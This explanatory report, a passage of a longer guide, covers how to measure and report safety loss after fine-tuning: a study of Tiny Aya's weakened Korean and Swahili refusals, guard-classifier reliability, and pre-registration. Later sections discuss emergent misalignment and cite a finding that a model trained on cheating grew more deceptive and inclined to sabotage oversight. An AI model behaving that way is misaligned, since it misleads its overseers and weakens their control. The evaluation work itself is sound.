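The team fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to work in about 70 languages. The training data were 1,800 everyday instructions with answers from the public collection Bactrian-X, 600 each in English, Korean and Chinese. The team trained a rank-16 LoRA three times, with seeds 42, 1 and 2. Each run made three passes over the data and took about 78 minutes on a laptop.

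The harmful requests came from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which has 315 in English, with human translations into nine other languages. The team set aside 24 for building repairs and tested on the other 291 in English, Korean, Chinese and Swahili. The Swahili prompts tested whether damage spreads to a language absent from the training data. The models answered with greedy decoding, using up to 256 tokens.

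The guard was the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which labels each answer safe, unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or might be judged differently across applications. Nikkumbh and colleagues counted both unsafe and controversial answers as flagged. The guard also labels refusals, so the study used this one model for both of its main measures. In its developers' tests, the guard had an F1 score of 79.3 out of 100 on English answers and 76.0 on Korean ones. F1 penalises both missed harm and false alarms.

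To check the guard, the team labelled 120 answers themselves, 30 in each language. Kappa was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili. The team also planned to rescore the main result with a second judge, but all three candidates missed the registered standard for agreement in Korean, so the team did not rescore it. Every rate in the study therefore comes from one guard.

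Besides plain fine-tuning, the team tested a repair called SafeGrad, which Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed for training data that contain some harmful examples. At each training step, SafeGrad computes two gradients, which determine how the weights move. One, $g_{\text{user}}$, serves the user's task. The other, $g_{\text{align}}$, keeps the model close to the original on a small set of harmful requests. If their dot product is negative, the two conflict, and SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the first:

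$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}.$$

It then adds $g_{\text{align}}$ itself to the update, whether or not there was a conflict. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict when the user's data were wholly benign. The data used here are also harmless, so much of any benefit may come from the added term, which pulls the model back towards its old refusals at every step.

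### Three hypotheses and two confirmatory runs

The team registered three primary hypotheses about the fine-tuned model:

- **H1:** the share of flagged answers rises more in Korean than in English.
- **H2:** the Korean share is lower after SafeGrad than after plain fine-tuning.
- **H3:** the model refuses fewer of the harmful Swahili requests.

The team had already trained and tested the models with seed 42 when it wrote down the hypotheses, so for that seed they described a known result. The team treats only seeds 1 and 2 as confirmatory, because their results could still have contradicted the hypotheses.

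The new runs answered the same 291 prompts as the old one. If an oddity in those prompts or their Korean translations caused the rise at seed 42, it would probably have caused a rise in the new runs too. The confirmatory test therefore shows that the effect recurs in new training runs, but not whether it recurs on new prompts.

These are the shares of answers that the guard flagged:

| | Original model | Seed 42 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
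|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, plain fine-tuning | 6.9% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Korean, plain fine-tuning | 5.2% | 19.2% | 15.5% | 18.9% |
| Korean, SafeGrad | 5.2% | 10.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Averaged over the three seeds, the rate of flagged answers in Korean rose from 5.2% to 17.9% (15 to 52 answers) after plain fine-tuning. The English rate rose by 0.9 points (interval −1.8 to +3.8). The Korean rise exceeded the English one by 11.8 points, which supports H1. With SafeGrad, the Korean rate was 8.4 points lower than after plain fine-tuning, which supports H2, but still 4.4 points above the original model's. Swahili refusals fell by 9.3 points (interval 5.2 to 13.7), which supports H3. All three hypotheses passed in every seed.

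The averages include the seed whose result the team already knew, but this makes little difference. With seeds 1 and 2 alone, the published rates give 10.7 points for H1 and 8.2 for H2.

The 256-token limit could have distorted the comparison. At seed 42 it cut off 34% of the original model's Korean answers but only 8% of the fine-tuned model's, and an answer that stops early has less chance to become harmful. The team regenerated every cut-off answer with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The rate of harmful Korean answers then rose by 13.2 points, and all three hypotheses passed again. They also passed when the team counted only answers labeled "unsafe", with the Korean rate rising from 2.7% to 12.7%.

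### Refusals and flagged answers by language

The broader readouts are less uniform. All the changes below are in percentage points after plain fine-tuning, averaged over three seeds, with 95% intervals:

| Language | Flagged answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmful requests | Flagged answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.9 [−1.8, +3.8] | −5.3 [−9.5, −1.1] | +3.7 [+1.2, +6.4] |
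| Korean | +12.7 [+8.9, +16.7] | −10.3 [−14.1, −6.5] | +5.5 [+2.1, +9.1] |
| Chinese | +4.4 [+1.1, +7.7] | −8.1 [−12.0, −4.4] | +7.5 [+4.0, +11.2] |
| Swahili | +0.3 [−2.6, +3.2] | −9.3 [−13.7, −5.2] | +2.5 [−1.5, +6.4] |

Refusals fell in all four languages, but the guard detected no rise in harmful answers in English or Swahili. Swahili refusals fell almost as much as Korean ones, so a team that had registered only refusals would have reported similar damage in both languages. If it had registered only flagged answers, it would have reported damage in Korean and none detected in Swahili.

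Both readouts can be right, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a gap of this kind in Tiny Aya Global before any fine-tuning. The model refused only 66% of harmful requests that mixed two languages, but a safe-or-unsafe test would have counted 96% of its answers as safe. Most of the answers that weren't refusals were confused, with the model replying in the wrong language, for instance, or treating the request as a translation exercise.

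Another possible explanation for the Swahili result is that the guard reads the language poorly. The team took the Swahili answers that the guard had passed, machine-translated them into English, and ran the guard on them again. The share flagged on either attempt was 17.9% for the original model and between 25.1% and 29.2% for the three fine-tunes. The size of this rise is unreliable because a second attempt can only add flags and nobody checked the translations. The rise is still a good reason not to read the +0.3 in the table as a sign that Swahili users are safe.

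The team also tried a second set of harmful requests, the 200 unsafe prompts in *XSTest* (2023). The share of flagged answers rose by 10.5 points in Korean and 1.8 in English. This supports H1 on new prompts, although the Korean versions were unchecked machine translations. The share rose by 11.8 points in Chinese, so Korean may not be the worst-affected language in general.

The last column of the table gives the most reason to doubt the main result. The team gave the models the 250 safe XSTest prompts, and the guard flagged 11.1% of the fine-tuned models' Korean answers, compared with 5.6% of the original's. Part of this 5.5-point rise could come from the fine-tuned models answering questions that the original refused, but Korean refusals of these prompts fell by only 2 points, so this probably explains less than half of it. The guard seems to react partly to how the fine-tuned models write.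 Some of the extra flagged answers may be harmful, but nobody has read them.

### What people found in the Korean answers

Human readers can show how much of the rise reflects harm. Every reading compared the original model with the seed-42 fine-tune, and the readers were not told which model had written each answer.

| Reader | Registration | Change in harmful Korean answers |
|---|---|---|
| An author, first reading | Before the reading | No rise detected (p = 0.22) |
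| The same author, second reading | After the first reading did not pass | No rise detected (p = 0.070) |
| First outside reader | Registered, but the marks arrived in a form the plan had excluded | +6.0 points [+2.9, +8.9] |
| Second outside reader | None | +10.4 points |
| Third outside reader | None | +9.6 points |
| The guard, same seed | | +14.1 points |

The author's marks hardly differ from the outside readers', even though their results seem to disagree. The first outside reader and the author gave the same mark to 370 of the 378 Tiny Aya answers they both read. The outside reader covered 225 prompts in a single test, and marked 11 of the original model's answers and 28 of the fine-tuned model's as unsafe. The author's marks came from two readings, each with its own test. Too little data in each test therefore explains the author's two misses better than a judgement that the answers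 were harmless.

Adding readers after a failed test is still a problem, because each one is another chance of a false alarm. But a false alarm does not easily explain these results, since the first outside reader's result has a p-value below 0.001 and two more readers then found larger rises. All three read answers from the same training run, so their agreement is not evidence about other runs.

There are other reasons for caution. An author recruited the first outside reader, who went through 640 answers in at most 101 minutes, an average of less than ten seconds each. The original model's answers were often longer, so a reader could sometimes guess which model had written an answer. The authors say the first outside reader did not know what results they expected.

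A small English check helps address the worry that readers guessed which model wrote each answer. The last two readers also marked answers to 40 English prompts. One marked 10 of the original model's answers and 7 of the fine-tuned model's as unsafe, and the other marked 7 and 5. If they had simply been harsher on answers that looked fine-tuned, the English counts should have risen too.

The human estimates are 43% to 74% of the guard's. If this is typical, the guard's estimates have the right direction but are too large by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.

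### Subtracting the guard's overreaction

The guard also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests, by 5.5 percentage points. An obvious correction is to subtract this from the 12.7-point rise on harmful requests. That leaves a rise of 7.2 points, a little over half the original, with an interval from 2.0 to 12.4.

Epidemiologists use the same idea. A negative control outcome is one the treatment cannot affect, so if it appears to change, something is wrong with the measurement or the comparison. *Negative controls and how to use them* distinguishes detecting a bias from correcting for it, and recommends that researchers define the bias's source and expected direction beforehand. Nikkumbh and colleagues added their harmless-prompt analysis after outside reviews of a draft, and call it exploratory.

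Subtraction corrects for bias only if the bias is equally large in both places. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call that assumption "restrictive and probably unrealistic".

*Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) gives a medical example of how a control outcome can fail. In one study, people who started taking statins were diagnosed with diabetes more often, perhaps only because they saw doctors more often. The researchers used stomach ulcers as the control outcome. People usually see a doctor about an ulcer because it hurts, whereas routine screening finds many cases of diabetes, so extra appointments would affect the two diagnoses differently. Likewise, the guard's errors on answers about killing a Python process may differ from its errors on answers about killing a person.

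The study's other languages provide a test of the assumption. The same subtraction gives −2.8 points in English, −3.1 in Chinese and −2.2 in Swahili. If these figures were accurate, fine-tuning would have made the model less harmful in all three languages, even though it refused 5 to 9 points fewer harmful requests in each. The figures are uncertain enough that all three could be zero, but together they suggest that the subtraction removes too much.

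One likely reason is that a refusal contains little that the guard could wrongly flag. The fine-tuned model still refused about half of the harmful Korean requests, but only 6% of the harmless ones. If false alarms occur only in answers that don't refuse, and at the same rate in those answers for both kinds of request, the correction for Korean is about 3.5 points instead of 5.5, which leaves a rise of about 9 points. This calculation also rests on an assumption, though its result falls within the range that the outside readers found.

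The problem affects H1 less because H1 compares two languages, and any error that the guard makes equally in both cancels out. The Korean rise exceeds the English one by 11.8 points, and still by about 10 after subtracting each language's change on harmless prompts.

### Three runs, and a margin for English

The study's intervals cover uncertainty about prompts but not about training runs. The Korean rate rose by 14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points with the three seeds. These have a mean of 12.7 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so the 95% interval is

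$$12.7 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{2.1}{\sqrt{3}} = 12.7 \pm 5.2,$$

or about 7.5 to 17.9 points. This interval covers new runs on these same 291 prompts, and one that allowed for new prompts as well would be wider. The corresponding interval for the difference between Korean and English runs from 6.2 to 17.4 points.

With only the two confirmatory seeds, the interval for the Korean rise would run from about −10 to +34, because two runs give almost no information about how much runs vary. The registered test is sound for the two models the team trained, but the claim that the recipe usually has this effect depends partly on the seed they had already seen.

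For English, the team reports no detected change. None of its listed checks sets a margin for the English flagged rate, but readers can compare the interval, −1.8 to +3.8, with a margin of their own. With a 3-point margin, the result is inconclusive, and the support company's rule would block the release. With a 5-point margin, the whole interval falls within the margin, so the English change counts as unimportant. The interval across seeds, −1.7 to +3.5, leads to the same conclusions.

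The original English rate was only 6.9%, so a 5-point margin would allow it to rise to nearly 12%. A company that had accepted that margin in advance could call the English model unchanged, but it would still have to explain why a 5-point fall in English refusals doesn't matter.

### A second model with divided readers

The team repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, which they had chosen before seeing any result from it. The guard flagged 19.2% of the original model's Korean answers and 40.3% of the fine-tuned models', a rise of 21.1 points. In English the change was +0.2 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +2.7, which is within even a 3-point margin.

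On harmless Korean prompts, however, the guard's flags also rose, by 13.1 points. Four people read samples of the Korean answers to harmful requests from the seed-42 run:

| Reader | Prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Rise detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 150 | 83 | 84 | no |
| First outside reader | 75 | 9 | 14 | no |
| Second outside reader | 50 | 9 | 20 | yes (p = 0.003) |
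| Third outside reader | 50 | 7 | 15 | yes (p = 0.039) |

Two of the four readers detected a rise. All three outside readers marked more of the fine-tuned model's answers as unsafe, although the difference was not significant for one of them. The author seems to have used a different standard on this model. Of 100 answers that all four people read, the author marked 57 as unsafe and the others marked between 20 and 29. However, the result with a p-value of 0.039 would not be significant after Holm's correction across the four readings, which would leave one detection. The team calls the Granite rise likely but not established, and that seems right.

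### The checks added along the way

The three primary hypotheses are a small part of the paper. The team fine-tuned models 45 times on a laptop and registered many further checks in a log that grew as results came in. In these checks, the Korean rate rose by 13.2 points when the training data contained no Korean and by 8.0 points when it was all English. It rose by 9.4 points with a different instruction dataset and by 10.1 points in a sibling model, Tiny Aya Earth. Two random changes to the weights, as large as those from training, produced no rise.

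Together these results suggest that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety in a language that was not in the fine-tuning data. But the team wrote the registered rules for several of these runs after seeing a result at seed 42, and it did not correct for the number of tests. These problems hardly matter for the large Korean rises, but they do matter for small effects.

The clearest example is a second repair, which mixed five copies each of 47 refusals from the original model into the training data. It lowered the Korean flagged rate by 2.7 points more than SafeGrad did, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.2. The p-value is roughly 0.02, which would not be significant if the team had corrected for even five tests. The refusals also came from the same benchmark as the test, and nobody read the resulting answers. The repair's drawback is clearer, since the model refused 15.0% of safe English prompts,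 compared with 9.8% after SafeGrad.

In the main experiment, fine-tuning had lowered the model's general task score from 6.32 to about 5.9 on a seven-point scale. This was a weakness because few companies would release a model that had become worse at its tasks. In another later check, the team therefore fine-tuned the model to summarise articles, and it became much better at this. The flagged Korean rate still rose by 4.5 points, but it did not change on harmless Korean prompts.

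The team tested two comparisons twice, first on answers cut off at 256 tokens and then on regenerated answers. With the cut-off answers, the Korean rise was significantly larger than the English one, by 3.6 points, and the team detected no benefit from SafeGrad. With the regenerated answers, the difference between languages was no longer significant, but SafeGrad's benefit was. Each set of answers therefore gave one favourable result, and the team reported the cut-off set for both comparisons, as registered.

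A registered gate also stopped one analysis. The team had planned to test whether storing some layers at higher precision would protect a compressed model's safety, but only if ordinary 4-bit compression caused a detectable loss of safety. They detected no loss, so they did not make the comparison, as the plan required, and they describe the hypothesis as untested.

The fourth hypothesis, about whether cleaner Korean training data would change the result, is also untested because the team could not clean the data well enough. Poor Korean data may therefore have contributed to the rise, but it can't be the whole cause, because the rise also occurred in runs without any Korean.

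That omission is the first of fourteen deviations in the paper, which fall into a few groups:

| Kind of deviation | What happened |
|---|---|
| A test that never took place | The hypothesis about clean Korean data |
| Registration after a related result was known | Rules for the runs with no Korean or one language, the second dataset and Tiny Aya Earth; all tests on regenerated answers; the author's second reading; the author's Granite reading; a test on compressed models; a third candidate for second judge and several analyses of saved answers |
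| No registration | The sheet that the last two outside readers marked |
| A rule broken or reversed | The team accepted the first outside reader's marks as a pasted list, and regenerated the summarisation answers after writing that it would not |
| Results left out or withdrawn | Another repair method, which the paper does not report; an early claim that shorter answers explained the lower task score |
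| Handling of data and runs | A file check showed some totals for the original model early; a different team member ran one repeat of the main fine-tune |

The six registrations made after a related result was known are the most serious, because the team could have chosen tests that would pass. None of the fourteen affects how the team tested H1 to H3 on seeds 1 and 2. The team released the guard's verdicts and most of the models' answers, so readers can recompute the main rates.

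### What is confirmed and what is still exploratory

| Claim | Status | Human readings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers rise more in Korean than in English | Confirmatory on seeds 1 and 2 | Seed 42 only |
| SafeGrad lowers the Korean flagged rate | Confirmatory on seeds 1 and 2 | None |
| Swahili refusals fall | Confirmatory on seeds 1 and 2 | None |
| The Korean rise does not need Korean training data | Exploratory | None |
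| The guard overstates the Korean rise | Exploratory | Seed 42 only |
| Mixing in refusals lowers the Korean rate more than SafeGrad does | Exploratory | None |
| Granite shows the same Korean rise | Exploratory | Seed 42 only, divided |

The study shows that this fine-tune raised the rate at which this guard flags Tiny Aya's Korean answers, and that the Korean rate rose more than the English rate. It also gives good evidence that part of the Korean rise is real harm, but that evidence is exploratory because people read answers only from the run whose result the team already knew, not from the confirmatory runs.

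Closing that gap would not require another fine-tune, because the answers from seeds 1 and 2 already exist. Two or three new Korean readers could mark a sample of them under a plan that fixes the sample size, the format for returning their marks, and the smallest rise that would count.

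## Reading and reporting results that diverge

A registered plan specifies which result decides a team's main claim. The team still has to decide how to report other measures that disagree with that result, as they often do after fine-tuning. In the Korean study, for example, refusals of harmful Swahili requests fell by nine points, but the guard detected no rise in harmful Swahili answers.

Suppose the support company enlarges its study to 15 training runs and 1,500 harmful requests, keeping harmful compliance as its primary outcome and 3 points as its margin. Its 95% intervals now extend about 2 points on either side of the estimate. Its results below are invented.

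### Primary outcome unchanged, a broader readout worse

Harmful compliance rises by 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +2.6. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the company can report that its training recipe makes no important difference to how often the model helps with these requests. Then an engineer runs an unplanned test, disguising some harmful requests as fiction, and finds that compliance with them has risen from 30% to 39%.

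The company can no longer say that fine-tuning left the model's safety intact. But it hasn't established that the fiction trick works better than before, because the engineer may have tried a dozen tricks and mentioned only this one. The company should find out how many the engineer tried. People should also read a sample of the fiction answers from both models, since a judge could mistake a more vivid story for more harmful help. If the new answers do give more harmful help, the company still needs to run a confirmatory test of the increase.

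A finding of no change may also hold only for the checkpoint tested. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no change in flagged English answers after three passes over the training data, but with half as many passes the rate rose by 4.8 points (p = 0.004). They ran many such checks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this increase could be a false positive. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a much larger set of fine-tunes, where harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. A company that stops training early can't rely on a result from the final checkpoint of a longer run.

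### Primary outcome worse, broader readouts unchanged

Suppose harmful compliance rises from 4% to 11%, while the guard flags the same share of answers as before. The registered conclusion is that the model got worse, and the guard's figure doesn't change that. The company might suspect that the additional compliant answers are too vague to be dangerous, but it can only say so after people have read them.

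The company should also check whether the unchanged readout could have detected a change. A guard that misses most harmful answers in this style will show no change no matter how many the model gives. If the interval for the change in the guard's rate runs from −6 to +6 points, the company has learned very little from it.

Sometimes the unchanged readout measures something else. In the 84 fine-tunes where Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals, their probe still separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request. That helps locate the fault, but it doesn't make the answers less harmful. The separation did shrink at the end of the chat template, so they checked whether the change was specific to harm by fitting another probe for an unrelated property, the length of the request. In the fine-tunes with weakened refusals, the length probe's separation fell to 58% of its original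 value, and the harmfulness probe's fell to 38%. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs that position in general, and a team that looked only at the harmfulness probe would have attributed too much of the drop to a change specific to harm.

The label "worse" can depend on the seed. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least ten points. In 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, some of the three runs met this threshold and others did not.

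### Readouts moving in opposite directions

Suppose the company started from a less cautious model, and fine-tuning cut harmful compliance from 9% to 4% but raised over-refusal from 12% to 26%. These results are consistent, because the model now refuses more of both harmful and harmless requests. The company should report both changes. It can't call the result "mixed" and conclude that little has changed, because a customer with an innocent question about killing weeds is now much more likely to get a refusal.

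Opposite movements are more suspicious when both readouts are supposed to measure the same thing, as with the small Llama model that became less harmful according to a guard and more compliant according to a classifier. The way to find the cause is to change one part of the measurement at a time:

| Possible cause | What to do | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent text | Recompute both readouts on readable answers only | The disagreement disappears |
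| Judge error | Run both judges on the same answers, and have people label a sample from each model | One judge's error rates change after fine-tuning |
| Different prompts | Run one judge on both prompt sets | The direction changes with the prompts |
| A real difference between behaviours | Repeat the test with new prompts and new runs, and have people read the answers | Both changes recur |

The first three checks need no new training, so a team can finish them in a day or two. The checks can overlap, because two prompt sets may give opposite results either when the model really responds differently to the two kinds of request or when the judge scores one kind badly.

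If the primary outcome turns out to have a fault that no registered gate covered, the team should still report the registered figure first, with the corrected figure next to it and an explanation of the fault. If the team replaces the registered figure without saying so, readers can't tell whether it corrected a fault or changed its mind.

### Primary outcome not measurable

A primary outcome can fail before fine-tuning begins. Lee and colleagues tested whether a model's refusals could survive harmful training. They excluded Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because it refused only 16 to 18% of harmful test requests before that training, and so had too few refusals to lose. The exclusion was reasonable, but it limits their conclusions to models that refused reliably at the start. A company can't exclude the model it wants to release. If that model fails a gate, the company has no primary result and,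 under its own rule, should not release it.

Such a failure is not evidence that the model is safe or dangerous. The team can still report its secondary outcomes, but it can't promote one of them to primary just because it is available. It should repair the measurement, for instance by raising the limit on answer length or using human labels, and then register a new test.

An unmeasurable outcome also makes it hard to judge a repair. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a LoRA update after training so that it interferes less with the model's earlier safety training. On the small Qwen model that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter, SafeLoRA cut the guard's harmfulness rate from 48.7% to 5.8%, and the science score fell by only one point. But the guard had misread many of the single letters, so nobody can tell from these figures how much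 harm there was to remove. In the Llama models, SafeLoRA also made answers more coherent, which can lower a guard's rate without making the model safer.

### Wording the finding

Here is how the company might describe each result in an abstract, beside a version that would mislead readers.

| Result | Fair | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Primary unchanged, broader readout worse | "We ruled out a change of more than 3 points in harmful compliance, our registered primary outcome (+0.4 points, 95% interval −1.8 to +2.6). In an exploratory test, compliance with requests disguised as fiction rose from 30% to 39% (+9 points, +5 to +13)." | "Fine-tuning on support transcripts preserves safety." |
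| Primary worse, broader readout unchanged | "Fine-tuning raised harmful compliance, our registered primary outcome, from 4% to 11% (+7.0 points, 95% interval +4.8 to +9.2). We detected no change in the share of answers that a guard flagged (+0.2 points, −1.4 to +1.8)." | "The fine-tuned model engages more with sensitive questions, and a standard guard confirms that its answers remain safe." |
| Opposite directions | "The fine-tuned model complied with fewer harmful requests, our registered primary outcome (9% to 4%; −5.0 points, 95% interval −7.2 to −2.8), but refused more harmless ones (12% to 26%; +14 points, +9 to +19)." | "Fine-tuning more than halved harmful compliance, making the model safer." |
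| Primary not measurable | "We could not measure our registered primary outcome, because 22% of the fine-tuned model's answers were incoherent and our limit was 5%. We draw no conclusion about its safety." | "We found no evidence that fine-tuning reduced safety." |

The last misleading sentence is literally true, which is why a reviewer could easily miss it.

Medical researchers call this kind of writing spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* lists several types, including claiming that two treatments are equivalent because their difference wasn't significant, and admitting that the primary outcome failed while stressing other results that were significant. Boutron and colleagues reviewed 72 trial reports with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin in the main text of 44 and the abstract of 49, according to *"Spin" in wound care research*.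 *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports that a non-significant primary outcome was the only factor that independently predicted spin in blood cancer trials, although there were too few data to show how strongly.

A few wording choices make results harder to spin. Nikkumbh and colleagues write that a change was "not detected" when its interval includes zero, and add that this "does not mean absent". They also write "guard-flagged" instead of "harmful", because the guard's label doesn't show that an answer would help anyone do harm. A reader who sees "guard-flagged answers rose by 12.7 points" knows what the researchers measured and can decide how much to trust it.

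*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for reporting harms in medical trials, advises against the word "safe" because it can suggest that a treatment does no harm, when the researchers may only have judged that the benefits outweighed the harms. People who evaluate language models can hardly give up the word "safety", since it is the name of their field, but they can keep "safe" out of their conclusions and name the behaviour they tested.

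### The order of a fair report

The registered primary result comes first, whatever it is, in the sentence the team wrote for it before the runs. If a gate failed, the failure comes first instead. Planned secondary outcomes follow in the order of the plan, including the uninteresting ones. Exploratory results come last, and for each the team should say what prompted the analysis and how many others it tried.

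An abstract has room for two or three results. One should always be the primary outcome, and another should be the most worrying broader result, even if it is exploratory. Junqueira and colleagues point out that many readers can see only the abstract because the article is behind a paywall. An encouraging exploratory result can go in the main text instead.

All the results should also appear in one table, so that readers don't have to gather them from different pages:

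| Readout | Status | Prompts and runs | Before | After | Change in points [95% interval] | After ÷ before | Judge agreement with people, before / after | Incoherent answers, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Registered primary | | | | | | | |
| | Planned secondary | | | | | | | |
| | Planned secondary | | | | | | | |
| | Exploratory: added when and why | | | | | | | |
| | Exploratory: added when and why | | | | | | | |
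| | Planned but not reported: reason, and where the data are | | | | | | | |

Several parts of this table follow Junqueira and colleagues' advice for trials. They ask researchers to explain why they left any outcome out of a report and to say where readers can find the data. They also recommend reporting both absolute and relative changes, because either one alone can mislead. In their example, 31 of 4,717 patients on the diabetes drug albiglutide had severe low blood sugar, compared with 55 of 4,715 on placebo. The drug group had 44% fewer cases, a difference of half a percentage point. Similarly, a rise in harmful compliance from 0.2% to 0.6% triples the rate and adds four harmful answers per thousand.

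Junqueira and colleagues advise against reporting only the harms that pass a threshold, such as those affecting at least 5% of patients, since researchers often choose the threshold after seeing the data. They also want zeros reported. A report of zero harmful answers should include the number of requests tested, because finding none in 300 requests is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

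They also recommend separating harms that researchers looked for in every patient from harms that somebody happened to mention. For a language model, this means separating answers to prompts that the team gave both models from a disturbing answer that an employee came across while chatting with the new one. The chance discovery belongs in the report, but not in a column of rates, because nobody knows how often the original model would have given a similar answer.

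### How misaligned was the insecure-code model?

The dispute over emergent misalignment shows how much can depend on which result comes first. The researchers who discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code tested it on eight selected questions and on a larger set of 48 that they had registered in advance. A critic of the work set out these figures for misaligned answers:

| Model | Eight selected questions | Pre-registered questions |
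|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% | 5.7% |
| A jailbroken GPT-4o, for comparison | not given | 5.2% |
| A Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code | 4–5% | 4–5% |

The critic argued that the striking results depended on questions hand-picked by a process the researchers had not shared, or on prompts made to resemble the training data, such as requests for answers formatted as Python code. On the pre-registered questions, the insecure-code model was hardly more misaligned than a jailbroken one. The critic conceded that a rate of about 5% might still be surprising, since the questions had so little to do with programming.

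Selecting questions by their results can inflate a rate considerably. A model might give a misaligned answer 5% of the time to each of 48 questions. If a researcher asked each question 20 times and picked the eight with the most misaligned answers, those eight would show an average rate of about 13% by chance. Asking them again would bring the rate back to about 5%. Without knowing how the researchers chose their eight questions, nobody can say how much of the gap between 20% and 5.7% came from selection. Some of it could be real, because some questions leave more room for a misaligned answer than others.

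The critic was responding to a follow-up study in which researchers trained chat models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 18 to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a similar model trained on insecure code. Fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent, compared with 33% for the insecure-code model. The critic thought this weakened the case for *broad* misalignment, because both the training and the test now consisted of giving people advice in English.

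One of the follow-up researchers replied that the disagreement was about the meaning of "broad". In the researcher's view, a model has generalised a long way if it learned to recommend the wrong vitamin and then suggests starting a pyramid scheme or murdering a husband. The researcher also cited work by OpenAI in which a model trained on examples of cheating at tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The critic then partly agreed, accepting that the effect was real but seeing it as ordinary generalisation, since a model can pick up "misaligned" from its training data just as it can pick up "sporty".

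The follow-up researchers reported that 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on sports advice had nothing to do with sport. But another researcher later found that answers from the finance-trained models, especially the smaller ones, often turned to money. The effect therefore seems broader than the critic first allowed but narrower than the headline rates suggest. Nobody in the exchange explained how the original eight questions were chosen.

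Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the effect exists with how strong it is. Whether the reported rate is 15% or 5% matters less for deciding if the effect exists, as a researcher on the original study wrote in the discussion of *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*.

The eight questions can show that the effect exists, provided that the original GPT-4o hardly ever gives misaligned answers to them, but not how common misalignment is across questions in general. The 5.7% is the better figure for that because the researchers fixed its questions beforehand.

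The comparison with the jailbroken model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the critic gives no interval for the half-point difference between the two rates, and because two models with the same average can misbehave on different questions. The most useful missing figure is the jailbroken model's rate on the eight selected questions. If it were also near 20%, there would be little evidence that insecure code has a special effect. If it were near zero, the two models would differ in a way that the average over the larger set doesn't show, though the researchers would still need to test new questions of the same kind to rule out selection as the explanation.

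In at least one replication, the choice of questions made little difference. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* tested small Qwen models fine-tuned on harmless data, using the 48 pre-registered questions with 15 answers to each, and reached the same conclusions with the eight selected questions. Rewriting the judge's instructions had a larger effect. With the new instructions, the finance and fiction models showed only traces of emergent misalignment.

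A fair abstract for the original result would report the pre-registered questions first: "The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to pre-registered questions 5.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a jailbroken model. On eight questions that we selected, the rate was 20%." Readers would still find the 20% rate remarkable.

### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Giving one outcome priority makes most sense when the danger is a false claim of success. The company running a drug trial usually hopes to show that its drug works, and with enough outcomes to choose from, it will find one that improved. The US FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) states that its rules aim to "minimize the chances of a false favorable conclusion". Under these rules, a good result on a secondary outcome counts for little unless the primary outcome succeeded.

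Safety evaluations after fine-tuning measure harm. A researcher who hopes to publish an alarming result benefits from a false alarm, and fixing the primary outcome in advance restrains that researcher just as it restrains a drug company. A company that wants to release a model benefits from concluding that nothing got worse. A non-inferiority test makes that conclusion hard to reach on the primary outcome, but does not protect against harm on other outcomes.

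Medicine treats harms differently from benefits for this reason. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an older guideline that the FDA also publishes, says that all adverse events should be reported, whether or not anyone thinks the treatment caused them. Although it says that researchers who test many harms should correct for the number of tests, it says that the Type II error, missing a real effect, "is usually of more concern". It recommends confidence intervals over significance tests here because a wide interval shows how little the trial could rule out.

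Junqueira and colleagues explain that harms needed their own guideline because trials reported them poorly. Published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. Across 522 trials, the share that followed each item of the earlier harms guideline ranged from 9% to 69%. Their new version therefore adds harms to the items on primary and secondary outcomes, instead of leaving them to a separate line near the end. The main guideline, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, made a similar change. It drew on recommendations from the harms guideline's lead authors, and its checklist, CONSORT (2025), asks for the dates of follow-up for "outcomes of benefits and harms".

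Safety evaluations differ from medical trials in ways that mostly strengthen the case for taking broader readouts seriously. A patient can report a rash that no researcher thought to ask about, but a team finds only the faults that its prompts bring out. Repeating a drug trial also takes years, while a team can retrain and retest a small model in days, so a false alarm wastes much less time.

How strong a warning should be before a company acts on it depends on these costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the harm is real, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of releasing a harmful model and $C_{\text{delay}}$ the cost of holding back a harmless one. Waiting is the better choice when

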